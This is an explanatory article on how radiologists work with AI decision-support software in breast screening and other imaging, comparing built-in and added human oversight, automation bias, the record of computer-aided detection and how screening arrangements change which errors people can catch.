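# Human-in-the-loop design of AI decision support in radiology and other clinical work

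## How does a radiologist work with a recommendation system?

Decision support software gives a professional a finding, score or recommendation to use in making a decision. In radiology, that professional is a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. The software is usually a neural network trained on many past examinations with known outcomes. It analyses the same images as the radiologist and sends its result to the radiologist's screen. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis and decides the next step. Hospitals use these tools on chest X-rays, CT scans of the head and lungs, and MRI scans of the prostate. The strongest trials concern mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women without symptoms for breast cancer.

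The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale, most of which are for radiology. The agency last updated the list on 4 September 2026, according to its news page, *CDRH New*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counted 1,614 entries in that update and put radiology's share at 76%. An earlier count, in RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*, gave 1,104 radiology devices out of 1,451 at the end of 2025. These counts of authorisations don't show how many hospitals use the devices. They also overstate the number of different products, since a new version can need its own clearance.

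### From the X-ray room to the signed report

At a screening mammogram in a clinic that uses a recommendation system, for example, a radiographer positions the woman, takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle, and checks that the images are good enough to read. Many clinics now use digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices through the breast instead of the flat picture from ordinary digital mammography. The images go to the hospital's archive as DICOM files, the common format for medical images, and a copy goes to the AI software.

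Transpara, a product of the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, is a typical example. According to the clearance documents published by FDA (2024), version 2.1.0 searches mammograms for calcifications (specks of calcium, which sometimes accompany an early cancer) and for soft-tissue lesions such as masses. It marks each suspicious region and scores it from 1 to 100. It also rates the whole examination, either from 1 to 10 or as low, intermediate or elevated. If the woman's earlier mammograms are available, it compares them with the new one and adjusts the suspicious regions accordingly.

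Saige-Dx, from the American company DeepHealth, does much the same. It draws a box round each finding and gives a suspicion level for each finding and for the whole case (FDA, 2026). Its newest version also uses earlier mammograms, partly to remove boxes that are probably false alarms, so radiologists may see no box where the previous version would have drawn one.

The results go to systems the radiologist already has open: the viewing workstation, the image archive (PACS) or the radiology information system (RIS), which holds the worklist and reports. On the workstation, the radiologist can overlay the marks on the mammogram. Companies other than ScreenPoint supply that display, so two clinics with the same software may present its output differently.

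Radiologists can also choose when to consult the tool. FDA cleared both products as concurrent reading aids, and ScreenPoint says in its summary for FDA that users may consult Transpara before, during or after their own look at the images. The clearance allows radiologists to form their own opinion before turning on the marks, or to open the case with the marks already showing, which leaves them without an independent opinion to compare with the marks. Both manufacturers insist that the tool is an adjunct that does not replace the physician's own review, and that nobody should base a decision on its output alone.

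The radiologist then writes and signs the report. Reports in the United States and many other countries follow BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). In the current edition, summarised in ACR (2025), a mammography report gives, in order, the reason for the examination, a comparison with earlier examinations, the technique, the breast density, the findings, the assessment and the recommended management. Software like Transpara informs the findings and, through its score for the whole examination, the assessment.

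That assessment is one of seven categories. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives a next step for each category and a likelihood of cancer for most. Category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete because the reader needs more images or the woman's earlier mammograms. Categories 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) carry a likelihood of essentially zero, and the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 (probably benign) covers likelihoods up to 2% and leads to a six-month follow-up or continued surveillance. Category 4 (suspicious) is wide, from 2% to just under 95%, so ACR splits it into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C (the remainder). Category 4 leads to a tissue sample, as does category 5, which covers likelihoods of 95% or more. Category 6 is for a cancer that a biopsy has already proven.

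At screening, readers usually either clear the woman (BI-RADS category 1 or 2) or recall her for further tests (category 0). Radiologists use the higher categories after those tests. The software's 1-to-10 score is not a BI-RADS category, though the two may look alike on a screen. A score of 10 places an examination among the most suspicious, but it is not an instruction to take a biopsy.

In the United States, a single radiologist normally decides whether to clear a woman or recall her. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers interpret the same mammogram. When they disagree, or in some programmes whenever either finds something suspicious, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel reviews it and decides whether to recall the woman. Double reading requires many breast radiologists, and Lund University describes the specialty as in short supply.

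A programme with double reading can also use the software at more than one stage. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a service that used the software as an extra reader. If both radiologists had cleared a woman but the software flagged her, an arbitrator reviewed the case. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them.

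### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader, human or machine, flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a research network that pools screening records, reports a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9% for American radiologists who read digital mammograms between 2007 and 2013 (*Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*). The sensitivity figure is based on 7,323 cancers, of which the radiologists flagged 6,367.

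A radiologist cannot work out from these two numbers alone how likely a flagged woman is to have cancer, because that also depends on how many of the screened women have it. The consortium's *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* gives 5.1 cancers found and 0.8 missed per 1,000 screens, or about six in all. The table applies the American sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer, and rounds the results to whole numbers.

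| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| No cancer | 110 | 884 | 994 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 115 women whom the radiologist recalls, five have cancer, or about one in 23, which agrees with the consortium's own figure of 4.4%. The share can be this low even when radiologists read carefully. They clear almost nine in ten of the 994 healthy women, but the 110 healthy women they recall still far outnumber the six women with cancer.

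Swedish readers strike the balance differently. Among the women in MASAI whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI, specificity was 98.5% and sensitivity 73.8%, according to a digest by epocrates, a clinical reference service, of the trial's final report by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. On the same 1,000 women that would mean about 15 false alarms in place of 110, and four cancers found in place of five. False alarms would still outnumber cancers by more than three to one. (The two sensitivities are not strictly comparable. A missed cancer enters the count only if it comes to light within the follow-up period, and that period was longer in Sweden.)

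With software, someone can set this balance directly by moving the threshold, the score above which the software flags a case. For 2D mammograms, the Transpara documents at FDA list a sensitivity of 97.4% at 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80%, and 80.8% at 97%. These figures are for the software alone, and a cancer counted as found only if the software marked the right place in at least one view. If they held in screening, the loosest setting would catch nearly all six cancers among the 1,000 women and flag 298 healthy women, while the strictest would catch five cancers and flag 30 healthy women.

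It is less certain that these figures would hold. ScreenPoint measured them on 10,207 examinations from several countries, of which 1,350 showed cancer, or roughly 13% compared with 0.6% in screening. Developers enrich test sets with cancers because a natural sample would contain too few for a firm estimate of sensitivity, but this makes flags look much more reliable in the test than they will be in the clinic. At the strictest threshold, about four in five flags on flat mammograms in the test set would be correct, compared with about one in seven among the 1,000 screened women.

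### Where the person stands

A radiologist can improve detection even when the software is highly sensitive. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans where radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the other 5%, because people and software miss different nodules. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls this diagnostic complementarity but cautions that a badly specified division of work can undo the benefit. The radiologist's place in the process therefore matters a good deal.

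*AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a one-page diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), distinguishes three common terms for a person's role in an AI system's decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must act on each case before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person supervises and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts without human review. A radiologist who reads every mammogram with Transpara's marks on the screen is in the loop. If a clinic let the software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without anyone looking at them, people would be out of the loop for those women, and a radiologist who watched the running totals and could halt the process would be on the loop.

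One product can put the same radiologist in the loop for the diagnosis and, at best, on the loop for the order of the worklist. Some hospitals use software that moves CT scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, to the top of the worklist. The software reorders the list without anyone's approval, but a radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a hospital where this cut the mean time to a report on positive scans from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also cites a simulation with chest X-rays in which urgent findings were reported sooner, but the longest wait for a report could grow unless the designers added a safeguard.

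Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who studied automation in general, divide a task more finely, into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They consider the degree of automation separately for each stage. In mammography, the radiographer does most of the gathering, with some help from software that retrieves earlier examinations. The analysis is heavily automated, since the software searches every image in full. People still carry out the last stage, signing the report and recalling the patient.

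It is harder to say who decides whether to recall a patient. The radiologist formally does, but someone has already set the threshold that determines which parts of the mammogram are marked. A label such as "elevated" also comes close to recommending recall. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, and can create new coordination demands. A radiologist who used to search the image now also judges the system's marks.

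That second job can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other available evidence. Experiments have measured this bias in radiologists at every level of experience. Radiologists show it when they recall a woman because the software marked something they would have dismissed on their own, or when they pass over a shadow because the software left it unmarked.

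Some writers use a separate term, automation complacency, for the second of these, and screening makes it more likely because so few unflagged women have cancer. At Transpara's strictest setting, about 965 of the 1,000 women would go unflagged, and one of them would have cancer. Readers who trusted the absence of a flag would be right about the other 964 and would get very little practice at finding the missed cancer.

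## When is oversight built in, and when is it added afterwards?

Human oversight means deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Built-in oversight is part of the system's specification and workflow, so the system cannot do its job without it. Added oversight is review, monitoring or audit that a hospital places around a system that would run anyway. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person is absent. Without a radiologist, the mammograms that Transpara has marked stay unreported and the women get no results. Transpara would keep marking mammograms, however, if nobody checked its monthly figures.

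That question is too easy to pass, though. A system that waits for someone to press a key cannot run without a person either, even if the person has no idea what the key releases. A fuller definition looks at each output of a system and asks four things about it:

1. Does the output take effect only after a person acts on it?
2. Does that person have a basis for judging the case that doesn't come from the system?
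3. Can the person refuse the output, correct it or stop the system?
4. Did the developer test the person and the system together before release?

Oversight of an output counts as built in if the answer to all four questions is yes. The questions are a synthesis of several sources, not a published standard, and some have better support than others.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act on the system's output. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians validating, refining or overriding an algorithm's recommendations at critical decision points. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) discusses the same role alongside that of a human in command, who keeps the final say over the system as a whole. It also warns that merely adding a person to the decision cycle doesn't settle who is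 accountable and may create new gaps in responsibility. The clinician's act is therefore necessary, but it tells us little about the quality of the judgement behind it.

### What an overseer needs

The tests about judgement and refusal draw on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The group, made up of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and works out what a person needs to avert a risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

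The overseer must have causal power, meaning they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an objection that everyone else ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts, so a radiologist who can recall a woman despite a low score from the software has causal power, even if the recall means extra work.

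They use "epistemic access" to mean a sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, understanding of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would follow. In mammography, it would include seeing the images and knowing roughly which cancers the software tends to miss.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this ability away, as can work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, which means they have to want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

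The test of an independent basis requires a little more than epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues discuss how a judge who sees a defendant's risk score becomes more alert to evidence that agrees with it. Software's marks on a mammogram could affect a radiologist in the same way, even one with full access to the image. One remedy they mention is to show the output only after the person has formed a view. Another is to make the person think about the case for a while before deciding, which seems to help somewhat but makes people like the system less.

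The four tests leave out self-control and fitting intentions because a designer cannot write them into a specification. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, makes the same point about intentions. Designers may be unable to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, although satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. A radiologist exhausted by a long session may still be part of built-in oversight, but will probably oversee badly.

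Joint testing before release has a different origin. Sterz and colleagues report that Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents and argued that no rule should rely on people to oversee an AI system until there is evidence that they can. Green's argument is about rules, so applying it to product releases extends it. The history of computer-aided detection in mammography gives a more practical reason for joint testing.

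### Where oversight takes place

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) maps who oversees what by separating a task layer, where the work gets done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In one example, software looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The task layer contains the search for a bleed, the software with its highlighted regions and probability scores, the radiologists who interpret the scans, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the people responsible for catching errors, their tools, and the time and authority the hospital gives them. The oversight layer always includes a person, even if software does the task alone.

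Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases, perhaps weekly or monthly, for recurring errors or drift, a change in performance over time. Those responsible can then retrain the software, redesign its display or restrict its use. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, and a compliance officer or regulator can demand changes or withdraw permission.

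Only real-time oversight can change an output before it reaches the patient, so only real-time oversight can pass all four tests. Systemic and compliance oversight are normally added afterwards, since the software produces its scores whether or not anybody reads the monthly figures.

The layers describe roles, and one radiologist can hold two of them at once. A radiologist who diagnoses a head CT with the software's help is working in the task layer. If the software mistakes a harmless calcification for a bleed and the radiologist overrules it, that is also real-time oversight. Reporting a run of such mistakes supplies information to the systemic level as well.

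Combining the roles gives oversight to someone who knows the case, but Sterz and colleagues warn that the roles can conflict. In their example, a manager has to invite the best candidates to interview while also guarding against unfairness in the software that ranks them. In radiology, a target for reports per hour could create a similar conflict, since time spent questioning the software lowers the count. Gaube and colleagues mention the same problem with targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

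They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head CT by filling in a template for each. In the hiring example, this revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. That is useful to people designing a workflow, but it doesn't show that hospitals using the template harm fewer patients.

### A drafted report and a single click

The head CT software in Gaube and colleagues' example also drafts a report, which the radiologist can edit before signing. A hospital could set up its workstations so that each case opens with the finished draft and a button to release it.

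An AI-drafted report isn't released until someone clicks to sign it, so the workflow requires a human action. Whether radiologists have an independent basis for judging the draft depends on what else they do. They might study the scan carefully, but after reading the draft they may look mainly for what it describes. If the system allows signing before the scan has been opened, someone can approve the report after seeing only the AI's text.

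Radiologists can reject the draft, but they then have to rewrite the report and perhaps explain why, whereas accepting it takes one click. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let its output stand if they think they cannot explain the override well. They also note that people under time pressure may not have time to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight can create an illusion of control.

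In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The experiment measured how people felt about a drone crash, so it can't show whether radiologists miss more bleeds when they only confirm drafts. It does suggest that giving overseers the final click may not be enough for them to feel involved in the decision.

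A different workflow could use the same draft. The software might keep the button locked and the draft hidden until the radiologist has opened the scan and recorded the main finding. If the developer had also tested radiologists working this way, oversight would count as built in. The classification therefore depends on the workflow, so a hospital can change the classification by reordering the screens.

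### A worklist that delays a scan

A worklist tool makes no diagnosis and only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, so it may seem that the radiologist would catch any harm it could do.

But a scan's place in the reading list is an output too, and it takes effect as soon as the software assigns it. Suppose a patient's scan is third in line and shows a bleed that the software has missed. The software flags five later scans and moves them ahead, so the patient is now eighth. If each scan takes six minutes to read, the diagnosis comes half an hour later than it would have without the tool. The radiologist may diagnose the bleed correctly and still be too late to prevent harm.

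Gaube and colleagues include changing the order of review among the ways a radiologist can intervene in real time. But to do this well, radiologists would have to know which of the unflagged scans contains a bleed before looking at them. They might find a clue in the referral note. Otherwise they have little independent basis for correcting the order, and the lack of a flag may even reassure them.

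A designer could limit how long any scan can wait. This is a sensible safeguard, but it is automatic, so it involves no human oversight, whether built in or added afterwards. To build oversight into the ordering, the designer would have to make someone confirm each change, perhaps the radiographer who performed the scan. That would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save, and the radiographer might not be able to spot the bleed either.

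Any oversight of the waiting times is therefore added afterwards. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve human-on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems, but a late diagnosis of a brain bleed is hard to call low-risk, even if it is unlikely.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, long before the current products. These programs marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist decided whether each needed further examination. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues,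 2015).

CAD was meant to be a second look, with the radiologist reading the mammogram before turning on the marks. Some study protocols required radiologists to record an interpretation without CAD, immediately review the marks and then record another interpretation. In a clinic, the order depends on the viewing software and the reader's habits. If the marks can appear at any time, reading the mammogram first is recommended but not enforced, and a hurried radiologist can start with the marks.

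CAD easily passes the tests of an act and of refusal, since it could not recall patients itself and radiologists dismissed nearly all its marks. Whether it passes the test of an independent basis is uncertain, for the reason just given. It is also weak on joint testing. Lehman and colleagues write that the early laboratory studies supporting CAD measured how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms, but not what radiologists would do with the marks.

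Even studies that included radiologists could use very unusual sets of cases. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* had 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening had passed as negative. In 31 of them, the woman later had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. About a quarter of the women in this set had cancer, far more than at screening, so the promising gain in sensitivity may not carry over to screening.

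In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of CAD in everyday practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and 271 radiologists read them between 2003 and 2009.

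| | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities in Fenton's study that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), the fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 after they started using CAD, and the biopsy rate rose by almost a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed.

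There were reasons to doubt that this finding was conclusive. The facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average, all with the same product, and the readings with CAD included just 156 women with cancer. A 2008 study by Gromet and colleagues found that CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still expected CAD to become increasingly important, provided that its designers paid more attention to some neglected issues. A 2011 study, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity.

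Lehman and colleagues answered some of these doubts by studying a larger sample, using digital mammograms, and showing that their results held when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. They found no significant change in overall sensitivity or specificity. CAD was associated with more detections of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 screens compared with 0.9), but not of invasive cancer.

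The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Automation bias may explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. They advise caution about their own result because it comes from a subgroup. The study was also observational, and these radiologists often used CAD at one site but not at another, so differences between the sites could have contributed.

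Neither study can show whether reading the mammogram before looking at CAD's marks would have helped, because neither analysed which the radiologist looked at first. Fenton's team recorded whether a facility was using CAD in a given month, and Lehman's team recorded whether a radiologist had used it for a given examination. More than 20 years after the FDA's approval, Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) wrote in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that research had still largely overlooked how clinics put CAD into practice.

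### Is it only a matter of degree?

The difference between built-in and added oversight is arguably one of degree. A radiologist who reads the whole mammogram before seeing any AI marks has a more independent basis for judging them than one who glances at it afterwards. Clinicians gradually become less able to refuse a recommendation as the time for each case gets shorter. A test before release can resemble clinical conditions closely or hardly at all.

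Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness, too, comes in degrees. They still use "effective" as a yes-or-no term for oversight that is effective enough for its setting, and they read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring such a minimum. The same approach works for independence, refusal and joint testing. Someone has to decide how much is enough, and two careful people may disagree about a borderline workflow.

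Whether a system requires a human to act before its output takes effect is closer to a yes-or-no question. If a drafted report goes out after two hours unless a radiologist objects, the oversight is added afterwards, because the report takes effect even when nobody does anything. This is true even if radiologists check nearly every draft in time.

This difference matters most when oversight lapses. If a workflow cannot continue until a radiologist acts, unread scans pile up and people notice. With the two-hour timer, reports keep going out, and the hospital may discover the lapse only when a patient is harmed or someone examines the records. A hospital may reasonably accept that risk for some outputs, but the two arrangements still fail differently, even if radiologists usually review reliably.

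### Built-in oversight can still fail

Oversight can be built into how a system works, but showing that it improves results requires separate evidence. Olawade and colleagues come close to linking the design to better results when they write that human-in-the-loop systems outperform both automated AI and clinicians alone. Their narrative review neither pools results nor uses a standard method to extract them, so it cannot establish how often these systems do better or by how much.

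Building in oversight does not guarantee better accuracy. With computer-aided detection (CAD), a radiologist had to act on every mammogram and could overrule every mark, yet the largest comparison found that radiologists were no more accurate with CAD and found no more cancers. They still protected women from a great many needless tests by dismissing false marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, finding one additional cancer among 1,000 women would come with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

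Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for effective oversight. The least demanding is that a person takes over when the AI fails. The next is that the person detects the AI's errors, and the highest is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Radiologists who used CAD were good at rejecting false marks, but they didn't outperform radiologists working alone. Whether oversight "worked" therefore depends on whether the radiologist and CAD together are compared with the software alone or with the radiologist alone.

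A clinic that wants to replace one arrangement with another needs a third comparison, between the two complete arrangements. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The trial tested the reader and the software together, but the paper appeared ten years after the FDA had approved CAD.

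## Which errors can a person still catch in each reading arrangement?

To compare reading arrangements, a clinic first has to know who looks at each mammogram and who can still change the result. The software can miss a cancer by giving a low score to a mammogram that shows one, or raise a false alarm by flagging a healthy woman. These two errors are enough to show how the arrangements differ.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and sorted the arrangements into three families: software that marks images for radiologists, software that replaces one of two readers, and triage. They use "triage" to mean that the software's score decides how many radiologists, if any, read a mammogram. Other papers, including *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, also use the word for putting urgent cases first. What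 happens to a missed cancer differs greatly between these kinds of triage, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Radiologists read every mammogram

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist looks at the images and the software's marks together and then decides. With double reading, two radiologists do this. Because people see every mammogram and make the final decision, they can find a cancer the software didn't mark and dismiss a mark on a harmless speck of calcium. But both radiologists see the same marks. If a missing mark makes one of them search less carefully, it may do the same to the other, and the second reading then gives less protection than it seems to.

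A designer can instead hold the marks back until the radiologist has an opinion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" of this kind from PRAIM, a German screening study. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without marks. If they find nothing suspicious but the software's score is very high, an alert shows them the suspicious region. They then change their decision or reject the alert.

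The radiologist has already looked at the breast when a false alarm appears, and may have good reason to disagree with it. If the software misses a cancer, it triggers no alert, so the radiologist has to find the cancer unaided. An alert can lead to an extra recall but can't prevent an unnecessary one.

PRAIM's software tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before they started reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, versus 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms in the AI-supported group, so people catch some of the software's misses.

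The Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), held back the software's opinion for longer. It released the opinion only after routine double reading and arbitration had finished, and only for women whom the software had flagged and the readers had cleared. This sent 12% of women to a further review, whereas PRAIM's alert appeared for fewer than 1%. The GEMINI reviewers cleared 96% of the women sent to them, more than half of them because earlier mammograms showed no notable change.

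Reordering the worklist also leaves a radiologist to read every mammogram and make the final diagnosis, but the software sets the order. As with the head CT scans, the radiologist can still find a case the software missed, only later, and a false alarm makes other patients wait. The delay usually matters much less in screening than it does for a brain bleed.

Sorting can also change how people read. PRAIM's viewer could show the mammograms tagged "normal" on their own, one after another. Across the whole study, including women whose radiologists didn't see the tags, the screening programme found 45 cancers among 262,055 such mammograms. At that rate, about one in 5,800, a radiologist could read from the list for weeks without coming across a cancer.

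### The software replaces one of two readers

In this arrangement, a radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software's flag, or lack of one, counts as the second reading. If both are negative, the woman returns to routine screening. If they differ, another radiologist looks at the mammogram and decides.

Programmes differ in what they do when the first radiologist and the software both read a mammogram as positive. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* compares two versions. One recalls the woman. The other accepts the software as the second reader only for negative results, so a second radiologist also reads every mammogram that the first wants to recall.

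If the software misses a cancer, the first radiologist can still find it, but a colleague then has to choose between the radiologist's suspicion and the software's negative result, and may choose wrongly. If the first radiologist misses it too, nobody else looks, whereas under ordinary double reading a second person could have found it. The number of cancers missed for this reason depends on how often the software and the radiologist miss the same ones.

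Which errors a person can still catch also depends on which radiologist remains. In the Danish programme simulated in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers were more experienced and more accurate than first readers, so replacing the second reader could be expected to lead to more missed cancers than replacing the first.

When the software raises a false alarm, the first radiologist will often clear the woman, and the second can then dismiss the flag. If the first radiologist is also suspicious, the version that accepts agreement recalls her without another look. Some simulations recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the software flagged, so a radiologist who was sure that a flag was wrong could not overrule it. In one such simulation, according to Sossavi, Roy and Molière, this rule would have raised the recall rate from 13% to as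 much as 25% at a German centre where it was already unusually high.

A person checking a first reading often corrects false alarms but can also dismiss a correct flag. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings by either AI software or a colleague, with the first reader's marks on the screen. Across both kinds of first reading, and counting each breast separately, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 missed cancers.

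Some of the software's false alarms were much easier to correct than others. The radiologists removed 29 of 46 marks on large, harmless calcifications, but only 9 of 42 on benign masses. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the software as one from a colleague, but they dismissed 13 of the software's correct marks. Of the 220 women in the test, 85 had cancer, a far higher proportion than in screening. The radiologists also checked every case, whereas in the arrangement described here they would see mainly the disputed ones.

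### Low scores get fewer readers, or none

The software can also decide how many people read each mammogram. In MASAI, mammograms that the software scored from 1 to 9 got one reading, and those it scored 10 got two. Readers saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only when the score was 8 or higher.

If the software gives a cancer a low score, the one radiologist who reads the mammogram can still find it, but there is no second reader to catch it if the first misses it. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram will get only one reading also knows that the software found little in it, even if the score is hidden. False alarms get more attention, since two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and can discuss them. In MASAI, women with scores in the top 1% were recalled unless the radiologist identified an obvious false alarm.

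A programme can go further and let the software clear women with low-score mammograms by itself, while radiologists read the rest. If the software misses a cancer in the low-score group, no one can correct the error until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screen. Radiologists still review any false alarms among the remaining mammograms.

A Spanish trial, whose abstract appears in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested this arrangement alongside standard double reading of the same women's mammograms. Radiologists therefore still read the mammograms that the software would have cleared. A programme that used this arrangement alone would lose that safeguard.

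Some simulated schemes also recall women automatically if their scores are very high, so nobody can dismiss a false alarm at the reading stage. The radiologist who does the follow-up tests can still correct it, but by then the woman has had the worry of a recall and at least one more examination.

### The same 10,000 women in five arrangements

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The example rests on these assumptions:

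- The software gives a low score to 5,700 mammograms (57%), including 3 of the 60 that show cancer.
- Two radiologists disagree on 500 of the 10,000 mammograms, and 125 of these have low scores.
- A radiologist and the software, as independent readers, disagree on 1,000.
- If the software shows an alert only after the radiologist's own opinion, it does so for 90 women.
- Marks, scores and shorter worklists don't change how radiologists read.

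The 57% and the figure for alerts come from PRAIM. About a quarter of PRAIM's consensus meetings concerned mammograms tagged as normal, which is why a quarter of the disagreements fall in the low-score group. The total of 500 is just a round number. Doubling it when the software replaces a reader may understate the increase, since in the test by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues radiologists disagreed with the software in about 20% of readings and with each other in 7%. The last assumption is too simple, but it keeps the arithmetic clear.

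| Arrangement | Initial readings | Disagreements to settle | Cancers on mammograms nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, marks shown during reading | 20,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Two radiologists, alert after their own opinion | 20,000 | 590 | 0 |
| One radiologist, with the software as the other reader | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One radiologist for low scores, two for the rest | 14,300 | 375 | 0 |
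| No radiologist for low scores, two for the rest | 8,600 | 375 | 3 |

Reordering the worklist would give the same numbers as showing marks during the reading.

The arrangements with a zero in the last column differ in how many people look for each cancer. With two radiologists, two people look for each of the three low-score cancers, but only one does if low-score exams get a single reader. If the software replaces a reader, one radiologist looks for all 60 cancers, and many of them will reach a second person only because the radiologist or the software flagged them.

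In the last two rows, 125 disagreements disappear because two radiologists no longer read the same exam. Many would have been one reader's false alarm, but some might have led to finding a cancer that the AI had scored low, so fewer disagreements aren't necessarily an improvement.

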